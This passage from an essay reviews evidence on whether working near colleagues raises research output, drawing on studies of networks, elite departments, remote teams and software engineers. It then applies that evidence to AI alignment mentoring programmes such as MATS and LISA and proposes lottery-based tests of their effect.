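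The main weakness is that universities chose when to join the network. Agrawal and Goldfarb had no instrumental variable, and engineers who already wanted to work with someone elsewhere may have pressed for a connection. They reply that the network would still have made the collaboration possible. The regression also compares late joiners with universities that had joined earlier, which Baker and colleagues warn against. The seven journals printed roughly the same number of papers throughout, so the study cannot show whether the network increased the total amount of research.

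Patents are better evidence on total output. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, found that inventors connected to universities patented substantially more after their university joined BITNET. The increase came from new teams of inventors. Corporate inventors without university ties did not patent more, so a general boom in invention is unlikely to explain the increase.

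### The vanishing advantage of an elite department

Kim, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Are elite universities losing their competitive edge?*, followed 3,262 people who worked in economics or finance at one of 25 leading North American universities between 1970 and 2001. They measured output in pages, weighted by the journal's impact and divided among coauthors, and used a fixed effect for each person.

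In the 1970s, an economist who moved to one of the top five departments published 1.68 more pages a year, a gain of 60% over the average of 2.79. By the 1990s the gain had almost disappeared. Of the 25 economics departments, 17 clearly raised their members' output in the 1970s and five lowered it. In the 1990s, two raised it and nine lowered it.

People may have moved up just as their work was improving, so Kim and colleagues also predicted where each person would work and used the predictions as an instrumental variable. The predictors include the flight time to the city where the person went to college, which is a good choice. They also include how closely the person's recent output matched the department's, which is a poor choice because it is related to later output. The table gives these results along with two others. The standard errors in brackets are calculated from the published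 test statistics.

| | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics departments that clearly raised output, using predicted locations | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Economics departments that clearly lowered output, using predicted locations | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Extra pages a year when colleagues average one more page | 0.160 (0.058) | 0.119 (0.033) | −0.131 (0.045) |
| Change in pages a year after an assistant or associate professor moves up | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.3 |

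Every row suggests a smaller benefit in the 1990s than in the 1970s, but the timing of the fall differs between rows. The gain for junior professors who moved up in the 1970s also rests on only 31 moves and could reflect sorting. The negative figure for colleagues in the 1990s is hard to take literally. Kim and colleagues suggest that brilliant colleagues make people too cautious. Alternatively, people may move up after an unusually good run and then return to normal, which would make good colleagues look harmful.

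Kim and colleagues attribute the decline to better communication. Among articles with at least one author at a leading university, the share with a coauthor outside the top 25 rose from about 32% in the early 1970s to 61% in 2004. The share written entirely by coauthors at the same university stayed at around 6%, so economists added distant partners without giving up local ones. Salaries rose most at the universities where the benefit had fallen most, which would make sense if professors had once accepted lower pay there because they expected to publish less elsewhere.

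But the study has no data on who had access to which technology, so it can show only that the two trends coincided. The measured quality of colleagues doesn't explain much either. When Kim and colleagues controlled for colleagues' output, the number of economics departments that clearly raised their members' output stayed at 17 for the 1970s and two for the 1990s. Most of the benefit of being in a leading department in the 1970s therefore came either from something other than the quality of colleagues or from something that colleagues' page counts don't capture.

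Comparing places also misses a benefit that spreads to everyone. Suppose a star's comments add one page a year to the work of each person who receives them. In 1975 only people in the star's department receive them, so being there appears to add a page a year. By 1995 the star comments on drafts from all over the country, so being in the department appears to add nothing, although the star is helping more people than before. Evidence from American life scientists who lost a star fits this account, since coauthors elsewhere lost as much output as those at the star's own institution.

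Elite departments still published far more per person than others in the 1990s, and the gap had grown. By these estimates, almost all of the gap came from sorting, with more productive researchers ending up in elite departments. Averaging over whole departments may have hidden benefits within a specialty. Data from the French contest for economics professors, covering 1990 to 2007, showed no clear benefit from a better department but a modest one from better colleagues in the same field.

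### Output spreads across departments and concentrates in individuals

If distance matters less, leading departments should lose some of their dominance. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2015), in *Collaboration, Stars, and the Changing Organization of Science*, found that this happened in evolutionary biology, but that the leading individuals became more dominant.

| Evolutionary biology | Earlier | Later |
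|---|---|---|
| Share of citation-weighted papers from the top 20% of departments | 75% (1980) | 60% (2000) |
| Share from the top 20% of scientists | 70% (1980) | 80% (2000) |
| Institutions per paper | 1.46 (1980) | 2.45 (2005) |
| Average distance between coauthors | 325 miles (1980) | 500 miles (2005) |
| Average gap between coauthors' institutions in the rankings | about 30 places (1980) | about 55 places (2005) |

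Agrawal and colleagues think that long-distance collaboration explains both. Stars train more students and postdoctoral researchers, who leave for other universities, often less prestigious ones. Once it becomes easy to work with people far away, a star has more former colleagues to choose from. In their model, a scientist has *n* former colleagues, and the value of working with each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *M*. The best partner is then worth, on average,

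*M* × *n*/(*n* + 1).

If better technology raises *M* from 10 to 20, someone with one former colleague gains 5 and someone with nine gains 9. But both have doubled what they had, so the star's share of the total stays the same. The model can explain a wider gap between stars and others, but explaining why stars' share of output grew requires another assumption.

The evidence is also purely descriptive. Most of the increase in individual concentration came in the 1980s, before the web, and stars did not increase their number of coauthors noticeably faster than other scientists did. Some of the spread across departments may reflect how papers are credited. When a star at Harvard writes with a former student who has moved to a small university, the small university gets credit even if the star did most of the work. These distant coauthors had often worked in the same place before, which is the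 most useful point for judging the value of co-location.

### Remote teams and disruptive work

Teams whose members work far apart may be productive and still have fewer new ideas. In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (2023), Lin, Frey and Wu compared teams based in one city with teams spread over two or more, using 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patent applications. The share of disruptive papers, meaning those with a positive score on the disruption index, fell from 28% for teams in one city to 22% for teams whose members were more than 600 kilometres apart.

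Most of that gap disappears when Lin and colleagues control for field, period, team size, differences between individual authors and other factors. The shares are then 20.4% and 19.5%. "Onsite" also means only in the same city, so two people at opposite ends of London count as being together. Distant teams' papers were cited more, so whether their work looks better or worse depends on the measure.

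The index itself is open to doubt. It is

D = (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *c*)

where *a* is the number of later papers that cite the article but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only the references. Suppose *a* is 6, *b* is 4 and *c* is 10, so that D is 0.1. If the same article had a longer reference list, two of the first six papers might turn out to cite something on it, and eight more papers might join the last group. D would then be (4 − 6)/28, or about −0.07, and the article would no longer count as disruptive, although its content had not changed.

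*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) shows that lengthening reference lists have pushed scores down over time. The same bias could affect comparisons between teams. If distant teams cite more literature, perhaps because their members have read different things, they will score lower without being less original. Lin and colleagues do not list the number of references among their controls, though they report similar results when they look for papers that introduce new scientific terms. According to the blog post *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026), a 2026 paper by Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors argues that a high score in the social sciences usually reflects relabelled ideas or missing citations, not a breakthrough. Their argument is conceptual and uses no new data.

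Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), in *Disrupting Science*, used the same index but followed teams that first published from one institution and later, with exactly the same members, from more than one. A team's chance of producing work in the most disruptive 10% fell by 0.6 percentage points after it became spread across institutions, and by more than 2 points by the fourth year. Following the same team is a better test than comparing different teams, although only 13% of teams published together in more than one year.

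Splitting a team reduced disruption in every period up to 2010, made no clear difference in the 2010s as a whole, and seems to have increased it after 2015. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to tools such as Zoom, Slack and Google Drive. They also find that splits did less harm in countries with more broadband, though that result is only borderline significant. *Disrupting science*, a VoxEU summary of the study, adds that after 2010 teams gained when a member moved to a higher-ranked university. Good communication may have let the whole team benefit from that member's new colleagues.

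Carl Benedikt Frey is an author of both studies, but their results differ for recent years, since Lin and colleagues report that remote teams are less disruptive in all periods. The studies define distance and disruption differently, and recent papers have had little time to gather the citations used to calculate the disruption index, so neither result is a safe basis for deciding where researchers should work.

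Lin and colleagues also compared what the same scientists did in remote and on-site teams, using 89,575 statements of who did what from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*. This comparison does not depend on the index.

| Scientists who took part in | Same city | Different cities |
|---|---|---|
| Conceiving the research | 63% | 51% |
| Writing the paper | 60% | 49% |
| Analysing data | 58% | 50% |
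| Performing experiments | 42% | 43% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that remote collaborators do the technical work and miss the conceptual work. But participation in data analysis, which they class as technical, also fell by 8 points. A simpler reading is that people contribute to fewer parts of a project when their collaborators are far away. Laboratories often bring in someone from another city for one particular skill after the idea exists, which may explain the pattern without any failure of communication.

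Distance matters more when co-authors differ in seniority. Those with similar citation records were about equally likely to have conceived the research together whether they were in the same city (34%) or apart (33%). When one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other, the chance was still about 34% in the same city but only 23% apart. This may be partly because a very junior author in the same city is often the senior author's own student. Even so, the difference suggests that junior people seldom help to shape a project from far away.

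### Generating ideas over video

An experiment avoids the problem that people choose their own teams. According to a press release on Nature Asia, Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav recruited 1,490 employees of a telecommunications company at five sites in different countries. They paired them at random, some face to face and some on a video call, and asked each pair to think of new products and choose one to submit. Pairs in the same room came up with more ideas, and more creative ones, but pairs on video were no worse at choosing which idea to pursue.

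The problem may be the screen rather than the distance. According to *Virtual collaboration hinders idea generation*, a commentary on the experiment by Horvát and Uzzi (2022), Brucks and Levav think video limits how much information partners can share. Brucks suggests turning the camera off while looking for ideas, so that people can walk around (Medical Xpress, 2022). If that works, two people in different cities could recover some of the loss by talking on the telephone.

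Brucks told CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, that the effect will probably not fade as people get used to video, because these employees were already doing realistic work. The researchers did not follow anyone long enough to test this. They also studied single sessions on product ideas, whereas a scientist may develop an idea over months, mostly alone. They excluded engineers in Poland, who met in a hotel and paid more attention to the refreshments than to the task. The experiment gives scientists a good reason to hold the first discussions of a project in person, but not to share an office all year.

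### What juniors gain and seniors lose

The best recent evidence on learning comes from software engineers at a Fortune 500 company. Its main campus had two buildings several blocks apart, and new engineers mostly got whichever desk was free, so some teams were all in one building and others were split for reasons unrelated to their work. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023) counted the comments engineers wrote on each other's code. Before the pandemic, engineers in the same building as their whole team received 22% more comments than those with distant teammates. Most of this advantage disappeared when the offices closed in 2020 and everyone worked from home.

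That is strong evidence that proximity itself mattered, because a difference in the engineers' ability would have remained after the closure. Anyone could have sent the online comments from anywhere, but people seem to ask colleagues for more help, and give them more, when they also see them in person.

The company later ordered people back to the office, which provided a second test. Using data from 2019 to 2024, Emanuel and colleagues reported in 2026 that sitting near teammates increased feedback by 18.3% and improved the quality of the code. The gains went mostly to younger and newer employees. A return-to-office rule also changes who stays at a company, but the effects were similar when people separated and when they came back together, which makes other effects of the pandemic a less likely explanation.

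Emanuel and colleagues found that experienced engineers wrote fewer programs when they sat near junior colleagues. Women both gave and received more of the additional help that came with sitting together, so senior women lost more output. They also found that people who sat near coworkers got smaller raises at first and larger ones later.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how long people stay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a senior engineer who sits with four juniors writes 10 fewer programs a year. Each junior writes 1 more program in the first year, 3 more in the second and 5 more in the third. The team writes 6 fewer programs in the first year, 2 more in the second and 10 more in the third. A manager who looked only at the first year would have the senior engineer work from home. If the juniors leave after that year, the company has lost 6 programs and their next employers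 benefit from the training.

Losing a senior researcher's time could do more harm than losing an engineer's, if the researcher's work is harder for anyone else to do. Juniors could also gain more, because learning to choose a good problem may affect all their later work. The study of engineers doesn't resolve either question, because it covers only one company and comments on code can help build skill but don't measure it. Emanuel and colleagues add that unemployment among young graduates has stayed high relative to older graduates in occupations that people can do remotely. They call this evidence only suggestive, and many other things have changed in those occupations.

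One of those changes is that AI models can now answer many of the questions that a junior engineer used to ask a colleague. The data end in 2024, so today's gain from sitting together may be smaller. But these models help most with questions that people know to ask, and newcomers would not think to ask about much of the tacit knowledge that Collins described. An experienced colleague may also notice a mistake just by watching.

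### Which tasks still need a shared place

The effect of distance probably depends on the stage of a project. Studies of forced moves and random meetings showed that being in the same place helps people find collaborators. Email seems to be better at keeping such partnerships going than at starting them. Agrawal and Goldfarb looked up the careers of the people behind 163 of the collaborations they studied, and found that many had once worked at the same university, usually as professor and student. The new teams in the patent study may also include such people, since a team can be new even if its members already know each other.

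Remote work may partly rely on contacts that people made in person years earlier. If it does, a department that sent everyone home would keep its existing partnerships for a while and might notice no harm. The loss would appear later, as people retired or changed topics and had fewer former colleagues to turn to. Studies of the first few years of remote work would miss it.

Once partners have agreed on a project, distance seems to do little to hinder the work, and collaborating remotely gives them access to skills they lack locally. The effect of distance on conceiving a project is harder to judge. The video experiment is the most convincing evidence of harm, but it covers only a small part of the process, and the results from the disruption index are small and inconsistent. People who already know each other's work may need only a few days together at the start.

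The case for regular contact is strongest for learning, and it depends on career stage. German professors who lost local colleagues in the 1930s showed no clear loss of output, although letters, trains and telephones were their only substitutes for local contact. Email is very unlikely to have made such people more dependent on nearby colleagues, so the result probably still holds where scientists work in a similar way. It may not hold in fields where professors now run shared laboratories.

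The effects on German doctoral students were large, and the evidence on software engineers suggests that people in training still benefit from being in the same place. The size of the benefit could be very different now, because a student with a weak local supervisor can get comments from someone better elsewhere. It is also unclear when in a career the benefit ends. Economists who moved up as assistant or associate professors in the 1990s gained nothing measurable, but they had already finished their doctorates.

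Working partly from home could combine the advantages of both arrangements, but this is difficult to achieve. Emanuel and colleagues found that, before the pandemic, a single distant teammate reduced the feedback that the others gave each other, even though they still sat together. One engineer explained that when a teammate was distant, the team held all its meetings online. If juniors come in on Mondays and their mentors on Thursdays, or if one member always joins by video, a team may pay for an office and get little of the benefit.

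## Applying the evidence to alignment researchers

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, even when the systems become too capable for people to check everything they do. Researchers test how models behave, study their internal workings, and develop ways to train and supervise them.

Funders and AI companies pay for junior alignment researchers to work near senior ones. Nobody knows whether this multiplies the juniors' output, because no programme seems to have published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. For now, any estimate has to rely on evidence from other fields, and some of that evidence applies to alignment research much better than the rest.

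### Shared offices and mentored programmes

The non-profit Constellation runs a research centre in Berkeley, California. According to its job advertisement for a *Research Program Coordinator*, more than 200 people from dozens of AI safety organisations work there each week. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened a similar office in September 2023. LISA houses small organisations such as Apollo Research, several training programmes and many individual researchers.

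Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, who founded LISA, argue that ordinary offices lack small kinds of help, such as a ten-minute chat with someone who will look for flaws in a new idea. They also state that researchers working alone are less productive, but cite no evidence. Even if they are right, sorting could explain the difference, since the most promising researchers are more likely to have found an employer or a collaborator.

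Office space is fairly cheap. In an early funding proposal, LISA put the basic cost of a 120-person office at $1.22 million a year, or about $10,000 per researcher, and the cost of a research fellow at about $100,000. At those prices a funder could support ten fellows with desks or eleven without, so a desk would need to raise a fellow's output by about 10% to be worth buying. The true threshold is lower, because people who don't work at LISA still need somewhere to work. When seniors are placed beside juniors, the time the seniors give up matters more than the price of the desks.

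Several programmes provide mentoring as well as office space. MATS, the largest of the four described here, has 631 alumni and over 100 mentors, including researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. LASR Labs participants work in small teams at LISA, and each team writes a paper. The empirical stream of Constellation's Astra Fellowship pairs fellows with senior mentors. Since early 2025, more than 200 fellows at Anthropic have worked on projects that the company's researchers proposed.

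| Programme | Length | Setting | Latest outcome figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks | Mainly Berkeley and London | 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in AI safety or security |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | LISA, in teams of 3 or 4 | 90% of alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security |
| Astra | About 5 months | In person | Over 80% of the first cohort work full-time in AI safety |
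| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | Shared workspace in Berkeley or London | Over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% joined Anthropic full-time |

MATS also reports more than 215 publications in four years, with over 17,000 citations.

These arrangements do not always put a junior beside a senior. Anthropic gives its fellows a shared workspace, where they sit near each other but not necessarily near their mentors. Their peers may matter as much as their mentors. In an earlier MATS survey, 82% of alumni called their peers the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. Satisfaction is a poor measure of learning, but sharing an office with able juniors could provide some of the benefit that people credit to the senior.

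### Why the outcome figures do not measure an effect

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, the evaluation specialist Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programmes, including all four in the table. None had published a comparison group of any kind, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results.

Selective admission alone could produce impressive figures. MATS (2026), an analysis of the programme's own applications, counts about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for the summer 2026 cohort. People who can win one of those places would probably have good prospects anyway. Thomas-Walters also notes that 30% of MATS alumni would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests that many were already determined to enter the field.

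A placement adds a researcher to the field only if that person would not have entered it anyway and nobody equally good would have taken the job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 75 of 100 fellows work in the field two years later, and that 60 of 100 equally able applicants would do so without the programme. The programme has then placed 15 extra people. If employers would have filled ten of those 15 jobs with someone just as good, the field has gained five researchers.

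Job placements are also weak evidence about research. When MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them, 32 of 123 respondents mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A stronger résumé may only change who gets a job, without raising the field's output as better skills should. But if employers struggle to identify good candidates, a programme that identifies them is still useful.

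Some people also count towards two programmes' results. Constellation has invited MATS alumni to apply for Astra. Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a study of over 600 alumni of nine fellowships, found that more than 10% went on to another fellowship.

MATS fellows who stay for an extension after the main programme are more likely to have published, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer contact. Across four rounds in MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 134 of the 179 fellows whose last round was an extension had published (75%), compared with 69 of the 116 who left after the main programme (59%). The longer stay may have helped, but fellows apply for extensions, and those with a promising project have more reason to apply. Fellows who stay also receive additional months of funding.

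No one seems to have compared remote and in-person fellows either. The spring 2024 MATS extension had fellows in London, Berkeley and elsewhere, but only 36 in all. MATS now accepts remote fellows only in exceptional cases, so comparing them with the other fellows would be misleading.

Ryan Kidd, a co-director of MATS, replied to the audit that the programme mainly aims to get strong people into the field faster. In an older survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. Thomas-Walters objects to combining "possibly" with "probably". Also, few people can judge what they would have achieved otherwise. Kidd adds that Coefficient Giving, a major funder, has investigated MATS's impact in detail, but it has not published the results. ML4Good, which runs training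 courses, responded to the audit by promising a comparison group for its next cohort.

### How far the other evidence transfers

Most MATS fellows are new to alignment research, so the large losses among German doctoral students are more relevant than the lack of any clear loss among their professors. But those students spent about three years on a thesis, while a fellow has 12 weeks. At the Jussieu campus, new neighbours took at least two years to start writing more papers together. If alignment research is similar, longer arrangements are the most promising, such as the new MATS Residency, which lasts 6 to 24 months.

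Alignment is also a small field, and many of its people work in a few places. A junior in London can probably meet most of the relevant seniors at talks and on short visits, which would make a permanent desk beside one of them less valuable. A senior who moves to Berkeley may stop helping juniors in London. Concentration could also narrow the field, since outsiders contributed more highly cited work after a star's death. After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS planned to make interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, less dominant in its research. Fox and colleagues want LISA to support many approaches because nobody yet knows which will work. A shared office can support many approaches if it brings together seniors who disagree.

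People in the field disagree about whether mentors are scarce. Kidd thinks strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows, and Thomas-Walters cites a review by Weronika Żurek that also finds a shortage of senior mentors. But a Constellation job advertisement describes a surplus of experts who are keen to give feedback and a shortage of infrastructure to support projects. Both could be true if many people can comment on a draft but few can teach someone to choose a good problem. For one round, MATS generally chose mentors whom its advisers rated at least 7 out of 10, so willingness to mentor was not enough. Alumni also benefited less from mentors who had little time or experience. If each mentor takes on more juniors, each junior may therefore benefit less.

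Many of the best mentors work at AI companies, which may not want to publish everything they learn. Anthropic's fellows mostly use open models and public interfaces, and their projects are supposed to produce public output. This lets them publish, but it may keep them from learning some of what their mentors know best. If alignment resembles early biotechnology, where working with stars mattered more than being near them, the people who gain most from a company's researchers will be its own employees. Those gains would be hard to measure, because a junior researcher who joins a company and does excellent confidential work may seem to have stopped producing.

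Even public work is hard to judge. Mathematicians can usually agree that a proof is correct, but alignment researchers disagree about which problems matter. One participant in the discussion of the audit noted a serious dispute over whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train models on people's preferences, has made AI safer. A paper that improves the method could earn thousands of citations without settling that question. At MATS, mentors' ratings also have little relation to reviewers' grades for fellows' research plans. Mentors' ratings on different criteria mostly rise and fall together, as they would if a general impression shaped them all.

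Contact is probably more valuable when methods change quickly, as in the first years of gene splicing, but the skills a junior researcher picks up may go out of date sooner. Good judgement about which experiments to run should last longer than a technique for examining one generation of models, which may be useless on the next. The evidence on proximity doesn't separate learning techniques from learning judgement.

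AI systems already do part of the research. Kairos and Constellation describe a platform that Matthew Kenney, a resident in their joint program, built to study the possible welfare of AI models. It can automate interviews with models and suggest annotations, while researchers interpret and approve the results. If AI takes over routine work, junior researchers will spend more time choosing questions and checking answers, skills that experienced colleagues are well placed to teach. But senior researchers might get more done by directing AI agents than by mentoring. None of the historical studies can show which effect is larger.

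### When mentoring pays for itself

The main trade-off is between what juniors gain and what the senior could have done instead. All the numbers in this example are invented. Let one unit be what a junior produces in a year without the senior's help. The senior produces 3 units a year and gives 20% of working time to 5 juniors, which costs 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 units. With *n* juniors who each gain a fraction *g*,

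net gain = *n* × *g* − 0.6.

| Juniors | Gain per junior | Total gain | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 20% | 1.0 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 8% | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.2 |

With five juniors, the break-even gain is 12% per junior. An 8% gain, about the size of the loss collaborators suffer when a star dies, would not be enough.

The row with ten juniors is probably too optimistic. In a 40-hour week, 20% of the senior's time is 8 hours, which is 96 minutes for each of five juniors or 48 minutes for each of ten. If the benefit shrinks in proportion, each of the ten gains 4%, and the total is 0.4, the same as with five. Adding juniors raises the total only if they learn from something the senior does once for everybody, such as a seminar, or if they teach each other what they learn.

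The result also depends on what the juniors would have done without the senior. Suppose the senior raises each junior's output by 20%, but another mentor would have raised it by 12%. The senior then adds 8 percentage points for each junior, or 0.4 units in total, which is less than the 0.6 units given up in exchange. Suppose instead that one of the five would have left alignment research. The other four gain 0.8 units between them and all 1.2 units of the fifth's output count, so the total is 2.0 and the net gain is 1.4. If someone equally good would have taken the fifth junior's place, most of that gain disappears.

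Both situations seem to occur. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 participants what they might have done without the program, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor and 21% mentioned working at a technology company that doesn't work on alignment. These are the participants' guesses, and they could give more than one answer.

As with the software engineers, the answer also depends on how long the juniors stay. If one year of mentoring raises each junior's output by 8% for three years, the total gain is 1.2 units and the net gain is 0.6.

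The senior's loss of output is as uncertain as the juniors' gain. Sitting near juniors lowered the output of experienced engineers, but alignment mentors often have their juniors work on problems the mentors care about. MATS mentors commonly listed progress on their own projects as a benefit of mentoring. If that progress recovers a third of the lost output, the loss falls to 0.4, and an 8% gain for five juniors offsets it. But if AI agents double what the senior can produce alone and don't raise the juniors' output, the loss rises to 1.2, and even a 20% gain for five juniors is too small to offset it.

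This calculation covers mentoring, which a senior could also do by video. To judge whether the senior should sit with the juniors, a funder would need to know how much more the juniors learn in person and how much more often they interrupt the senior. A senior can also help a department by attracting better recruits, but in a small field many of those recruits would have done alignment research somewhere else.

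### A test that programmes could run

Programmes could start with the records they already have. Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants who scored just above the admission cutoff with those who scored just below it. The two groups should be nearly equal in ability, and their employment and publication records are mostly public.

Comparing applicants just above and just below a cutoff would be difficult at MATS, where no single score decides who gets in. For the summer 2026 round, MATS used a central score to pick roughly 600 applicants for the last stage, and mentors then ranked those who had applied to them. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, mentors ranked none of the 14 people with the lowest scores among those who had advanced in the regular way. Applicants on either side of the cutoff therefore had almost no chance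 of a place, so comparing them would show nothing about the programme. It would be better to compare the last person each mentor accepted with the first one on the waiting list. However, mentors may have had good reasons for ranking one above the other, so a lottery would be more convincing.

There is a good case for a lottery among applicants who seem about equally strong. In three recent MATS cohorts, information from applications explained only 8 to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. Among 87 applicants who took an outside work test, the correlation between the central score and the test result was 0.05. Most weak applicants had already dropped out, which lowers the correlation, but a lottery would involve a similarly narrow group.

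What the lottery assigns determines what the test can measure.

| Assigned at random | Who takes part | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Applicants whom a mentor considers equally good | The whole programme, including money, peers and reputation |
| Mentor | Fellows whom a senior and a less experienced mentor would both accept | The value of a more senior mentor |
| Cohort | Fellows willing to work either in person or remotely | The value of being together |
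| Desk | Fellows in the same office with similar mentoring | The value of sitting near a senior |

An admission lottery would be the most useful for a funder deciding whether to support MATS, but it could not show whether the senior researchers mattered. A desk lottery would test co-location more directly and be the easiest to run. An office such as LISA could seat some newcomers within a few metres of a senior researcher and others on a different floor. Everyone would still get a desk, a stipend and a mentor.

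Kidd's main objection to randomising admission is that mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their own fellows. A desk lottery avoids this problem, and a mentor lottery could too if each mentor approved every candidate before the draw. Kidd also argues that AI is advancing too fast to risk weaker cohorts or to wait 6 to 18 months for results. That is a reason to avoid experiments that turn strong people away, but such fast progress also weakens the case for mentoring, since much of the benefit may take several years to appear. For a manager who expects only one useful year, the first-year figures are the relevant ones, and they show that an 8% gain for five juniors is a loss overall.

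The test should nevertheless run for at least two years. Only 12 of the 87 fellows in a recent MATS cohort had published after about six months, compared with 26 of 42 in another cohort after about two years. The aim is also to learn whether the juniors become better researchers themselves, and early papers are weaker evidence of that because they are likely to be joint work with the mentor.

After two years, a panel could read each junior's best two pieces of work without knowing who wrote them, who mentored the author or where the author sat. Reviewers should come from rival schools of thought, so that readers can see whether the result depends on one school's taste, and they should rate importance separately from execution. In a small field, reviewers will recognise some of the authors, so they should guess which group each person was in. If they guess no better than chance, the blinding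 has worked. Companies could let a reviewer read confidential work under a non-disclosure agreement. The organisers should publish their measures in advance, keep track of everyone in the lottery, including people who leave the field, and record what the seniors produce.

Rejected applicants often try again, and if some later get in, an admission lottery would understate the program's effect. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of about 2,200 applicants had applied before. If a quarter of those who lose the lottery get in later and benefit just as much, the measured difference will be three-quarters of the true effect.

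The main obstacle is the number of people needed. A standard formula for the size of each group is

*N* = 2 × (2.8/*d*)²

where *d* is the effect divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. It gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Research output varies a lot between people, so suppose its standard deviation equals its average.

| True gain | People in each group | Total |
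|---|---|---|
| 20% | 392 | 784 |
| 12% | 1,089 | 2,178 |
| 8% | 2,450 | 4,900 |

Żurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will complete research programmes in 2026. A study would need about as many people as the whole field trains in a year to detect a 12% gain, the break-even point for five juniors. If information from applications explains a quarter of the variation in output, adjusting for it would reduce the required sample by a quarter. But several juniors will share each senior, so their results won't be independent, and the study will need a larger sample to compensate.

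Testing for a 20% gain is more realistic, though MATS alone would need six or seven cohorts to reach 784 people. Programmes would do better to pool their data. Kairos, which supports AI safety training, is building Talent Commons, a shared database of applicants and participants who have agreed to be included, and is working with MATS and Constellation on an early pilot. The database is meant for recruitment, but with the participants' consent it could also help researchers follow both the winners and losers of a lottery.

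A pooled test might still miss the people who have the most impact. One commenter on the audit, who has rated hundreds of ML4Good applicants, thinks that the top three participants in a course often have more impact than the other 12 combined. A lottery among borderline applicants would leave such people out. Thomas-Walters replies that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. A desk lottery could include them, because it wouldn't require turning any of them away, but there are so few of them that it would take many cohorts to learn whether a senior neighbour made any difference.
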